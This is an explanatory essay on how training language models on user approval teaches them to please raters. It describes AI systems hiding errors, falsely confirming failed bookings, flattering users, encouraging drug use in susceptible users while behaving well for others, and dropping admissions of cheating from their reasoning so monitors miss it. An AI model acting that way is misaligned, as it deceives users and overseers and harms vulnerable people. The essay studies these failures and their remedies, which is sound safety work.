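Training on the raters' feedback finds the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. If that policy isn't truly the best one, it has a lower $J$ than the best policy but a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. Its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must therefore be higher, which means that raters overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call more overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call it *overjustification* when a policy reduces underestimation in a way that lowers $J$. For example, a student might spend a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done and leave no time to plan next week's.

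The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it holds for any rater whose estimates come from partial observations, however careful the rater is. Lang and colleagues assume preference comparisons, but the same argument should apply to a single approval label, since it also reflects what the rater saw.

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The installation works half the time, and a success is worth 10 to the user. Skipping the installation is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the user doesn't know there is anything to repair. A user who finds a blank log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried.

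| Behaviour | True value | Value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 3 | 3 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

Feedback from this user teaches the assistant to hide errors. Showing them becomes the better strategy only if the user is more than 80% sure that a blank log hides a failure. Once the assistant has learned to hide errors, every blank log does hide one, so a user who knew this would value hiding at 2.5, and the incentive to hide them would disappear. Lang and colleagues prove this for an ideal rater who knows exactly how the policy behaves. Policy-dependent feedback could therefore help, but only from people who can find out what the model hides.

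### Answers that people like too much

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then published two explanations.

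OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels only as one of the signals OpenAI normally uses to shape its models.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the role of thumbs data more specifically. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. In OpenAI's early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so OpenAI thinks it probably amplified the shift. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so the size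 of its contribution is unknown.

An extra reward can have this effect without being large. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering answer scores higher when $0.4w > 0.2(1-w)$, or when $w$ is above one-third. Below that point, the thumbs reward looks harmless. A second change that slightly weakens the main reward could then put the flattering answer ahead, even though neither change would have done so alone.

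The tests before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which were much the same signal as the new reward, so it wasn't an independent check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

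#### Hearts at Meta

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues compared two models trained partly on predicted hearts with one trained only on helpfulness and safety. Each model answered at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
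| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rate of hearts and the share of responses with "bye" come from live traffic, while the helpfulness scores come from a reward model. Hearts were so rare that the 28% gain amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 responses. The 9.7% gain is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers stayed about the same length. They also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question. Users often closed a conversation with a heart, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the models learned to end conversations. In one exchange, the model trained most strongly on hearts kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Scores from the safety reward model fell. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support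 and casual companionship, where a warm tone may be part of what people want but can also replace good advice.

Before any of this training, the heart classifier had looked excellent. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts users sent. But no one had trained those versions directly to earn hearts, and the correlation didn't measure helpfulness, so it couldn't show whether hearts would still go with helpfulness in a model that was trained that way. When Han and colleagues did train for hearts, users sent more of them, so the classifier had predicted hearts correctly and the problem was using hearts as the training goal.

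#### Do people prefer flattery when it harms them?

In a *Science* study with 2,405 participants, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred sycophantic answers, although those answers left them less willing to apologise. An approval label records the rater's preference but not the effect on the person owed an apology, who doesn't rate the answer. Careful reading doesn't help much either, because a rater can fully understand a flattering answer and still sincerely approve it.

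### When the model changes the rater

A model can also earn approval by influencing what people do or believe before they judge it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for this with repeated rounds of KTO. In each round, the latest model talked to users simulated by other language models. These simulated users labeled especially good or bad conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the new labels.

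The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and built four kinds of conversation:

- A user describes a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot that acts as a therapist, and approves if it supports the urge.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, then acts on the chatbot's advice and judges the rest of the conversation in light of how it went.
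- A user asks about politics and approves of agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. It came closest to changing the rater in the conversations about advice. There it learned to leave out the dangers of a harmful act, and the simulated user went ahead and had a good experience, which improved the later feedback. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because the good experience was built into the simulation. The same kinds of behaviour appeared when they trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

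#### Aiming at a small group

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. The background text for these users suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. When just 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

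The training objective is an average over prompts, so if the model can tell from the conversation which kind of user it has, it can change its answers to one group without losing any approval from the other. A smaller group slows the learning because it supplies fewer labels, but it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most approval. The group's share of the labels may also be larger than its share of users. If 2% of users are susceptible and they rate answers five times as often as everyone else, they provide about 9% of the labels.

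Targeted behaviour is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when every simulated user was susceptible, and no change when only 2% were. These tests contain few conversations in which the model would behave badly. A developer would be more likely to find the problem by examining conversations like those used in training.

The simulation can't show how many real people would reward such answers, or whether they would reveal enough about themselves for a model to recognise them. It also can't show how beliefs shift over weeks of use, because each conversation had only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but training became unstable. The experiment does show that if some users reliably approve of harmful answers and can be recognised from the conversation, a training method designed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels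 can teach a model to identify and exploit them. The researchers didn't test this on real people because that would have meant repeatedly giving them a model that might encourage self-destructive behaviour.

### Would heavier rejections help?

Giving rejections more weight seems a natural response, but it acts only on faults that raters notice. Suppose a booking has failed. The model can admit this, which 30% of users would approve, or falsely confirm the booking, which 90% would approve because they can't see the error. Under KTO, an output with approval rate $p$ receives a net push of

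$$\lambda_D\, p - \lambda_U (1-p) = (\lambda_D + \lambda_U)\,p - \lambda_U,$$

if its distance from the reference point is ignored. With the approval weight fixed at 1, the pushes per label are:

| Rejection weight | Honest message | False confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| 4 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 | −6.7 | −0.1 |

At a weight of 10, training finally discourages the false confirmation, but it discourages the honest message 67 times as strongly. The difference between training's push on each message is always $(\lambda_D + \lambda_U)$ times the difference in approval, so no positive weights can make training favour the honest message over the false confirmation.

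Weighting helps when raters catch a fault often enough for the cut-off to fall between the approval rates of right and wrong answers. But if training then makes wrong answers as convincing to raters as right ones, as it partly did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, no weight can separate them.

#### Penalties on what the model admits

A rejection can also teach a model to stop mentioning a fault. If users reject answers that include "I couldn't run the tests", the model can learn to run the tests or to leave out the sentence, and leaving it out is usually easier.

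The same pressure can also affect the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), that many models produce before they answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, reports that penalising a model for admitting a form of cheating in its final answer also removed the admission from its reasoning. Users' rejections apply to final answers, so they could have this effect even if a developer never trains on the reasoning directly.

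Google's policy is to avoid training against the systems that monitor a model's reasoning. This preserves some evidence of hidden faults, which a developer can then investigate by other means. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the policy from Google's safety report on the model of that name and suggests that indirect pressure may still be making such monitoring harder.

### Testing the proposed remedies

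#### KL penalties

A KL penalty doesn't depend on whether the model's answers become better or just more flattering. Suppose the reference model falsely confirms a failed booking 5% of the time, and approval rates are again 90% for the false confirmation and 30% for the honest message. If the reward is the approval rate, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a false confirmation by $e^{0.6/\beta}$.

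| $\beta$ | False confirmations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 9% |

A strong penalty limits rater-pleasing behaviour, but it limits a real improvement just as much if both earn the same extra approval. The penalty works best against behaviour that the reference model almost never shows, so it protects less against flattery, which ordinary chat models already produce.

Meta's models learned to say goodbye despite a KL penalty, much as a small Gemma model exploited its reward model under PMPO. The average KL divergence is also a poor way to detect targeted behaviour. If false confirmations rose from 5% to 95% in 2% of conversations and nothing else changed, the average divergence would be about 0.05, small enough to overlook.

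#### Fresh labels

A reward model learns from outputs that people have already labelled. As the policy changes, it produces outputs unlike those, and training favours the ones that the reward model overrates. Labelling the new outputs can correct this.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, studied a judge that becomes outdated in this way, though without human labels. They trained a model to propose changes to how other language models learn. Testing every proposal would have taken over a million hours on high-end chips, so they used a second language model's predictions of the results, based on records of past experiments, as the reward.

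When those records stayed fixed, the judge eventually ranked proposals worse than chance would. To prevent this, the researchers periodically paused to run the proposals that the judge rated highest and add the measured results to its records. This largely preserved the judge's ability to rank new proposals. It also required few real experiments, because their number didn't depend on how many proposals the model wrote.

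For a chatbot, the equivalent would be having people check the answers that the reward model scores highest, because overrated answers are concentrated there. But Lin and colleagues updated their judge with measured results rather than more opinions. Williams and colleagues' model received new labels in every round and still learned to manipulate, because the simulated users approved of the manipulation each time. New labels keep a reward model consistent with its raters' judgments, so they don't correct mistakes that the raters keep making.

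#### Later judgement

A traveller may thank a chatbot for confirming a booking, then learn at the airport that the confirmation was false. Asking for the rating later would catch errors that become apparent without anyone checking for them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

Delay has drawbacks, though. Many other answers and events come between the advice and the verdict, so it is hard to tell which answer led to the verdict. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from a response than hearts are. Some faults are also never noticed. Someone who didn't apologise because a chatbot took their side may remain satisfied for years, and a person whose views the model has changed will judge by their new views.

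#### Better-informed judgement

Giving raters more information or expertise is the most direct remedy for hidden errors. Raters who can see the error log, for example, don't need to guess what a blank log means. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness show how much this remedy could achieve.

Giving raters more time isn't enough by itself. The reward model that produced the largest rise in wrong verdicts had learned from people who worked without a time limit. Showing raters everything isn't enough either, because errors are almost as hard to find in a log with thousands of lines as in a blank one. One compromise is to give experts full access to a small sample of outputs and use ordinary labels for the rest.

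Lang and colleagues tested another approach, a learning algorithm that accounts for what the rater could see. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy. The adjusted method found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The method also requires knowledge of what raters believe about the things they can't see, and in some cases several possible goals fit the same feedback even when those beliefs are known perfectly.

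Giving raters more information helps less against flattery, because they already see the whole answer. A third party may judge the answer better than the person being flattered. In the therapy conversations, an outside reader could easily have seen that the chatbot shouldn't encourage drug use, whatever the user thought of the response.

#### Combining user labels with other signals

Most developers combine user feedback with other rewards, as Meta and OpenAI did. If they add the scores together, enough approval can make up for a loss of helpfulness or honesty. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the answer is already helpful. In the earlier example, the main reward gave the flattering answer 0.6, so with a minimum of 0.7 that answer would gain nothing from predicted hearts, however much users liked it. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if the helpfulness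 score remained accurate during training.

Williams and colleagues mixed in preference data about safety, split into approvals and rejections, at up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which would have made the problem harder to notice.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter rarely flagged this as harmful, and a model can still learn harmful behaviour that a filter misses.

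A developer can also keep a signal out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a model. The expert testers' unease about GPT-4o was useful evidence partly because the model had not been trained to satisfy them. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Such a check can weaken over time, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until a model passes is indirectly training on the test.
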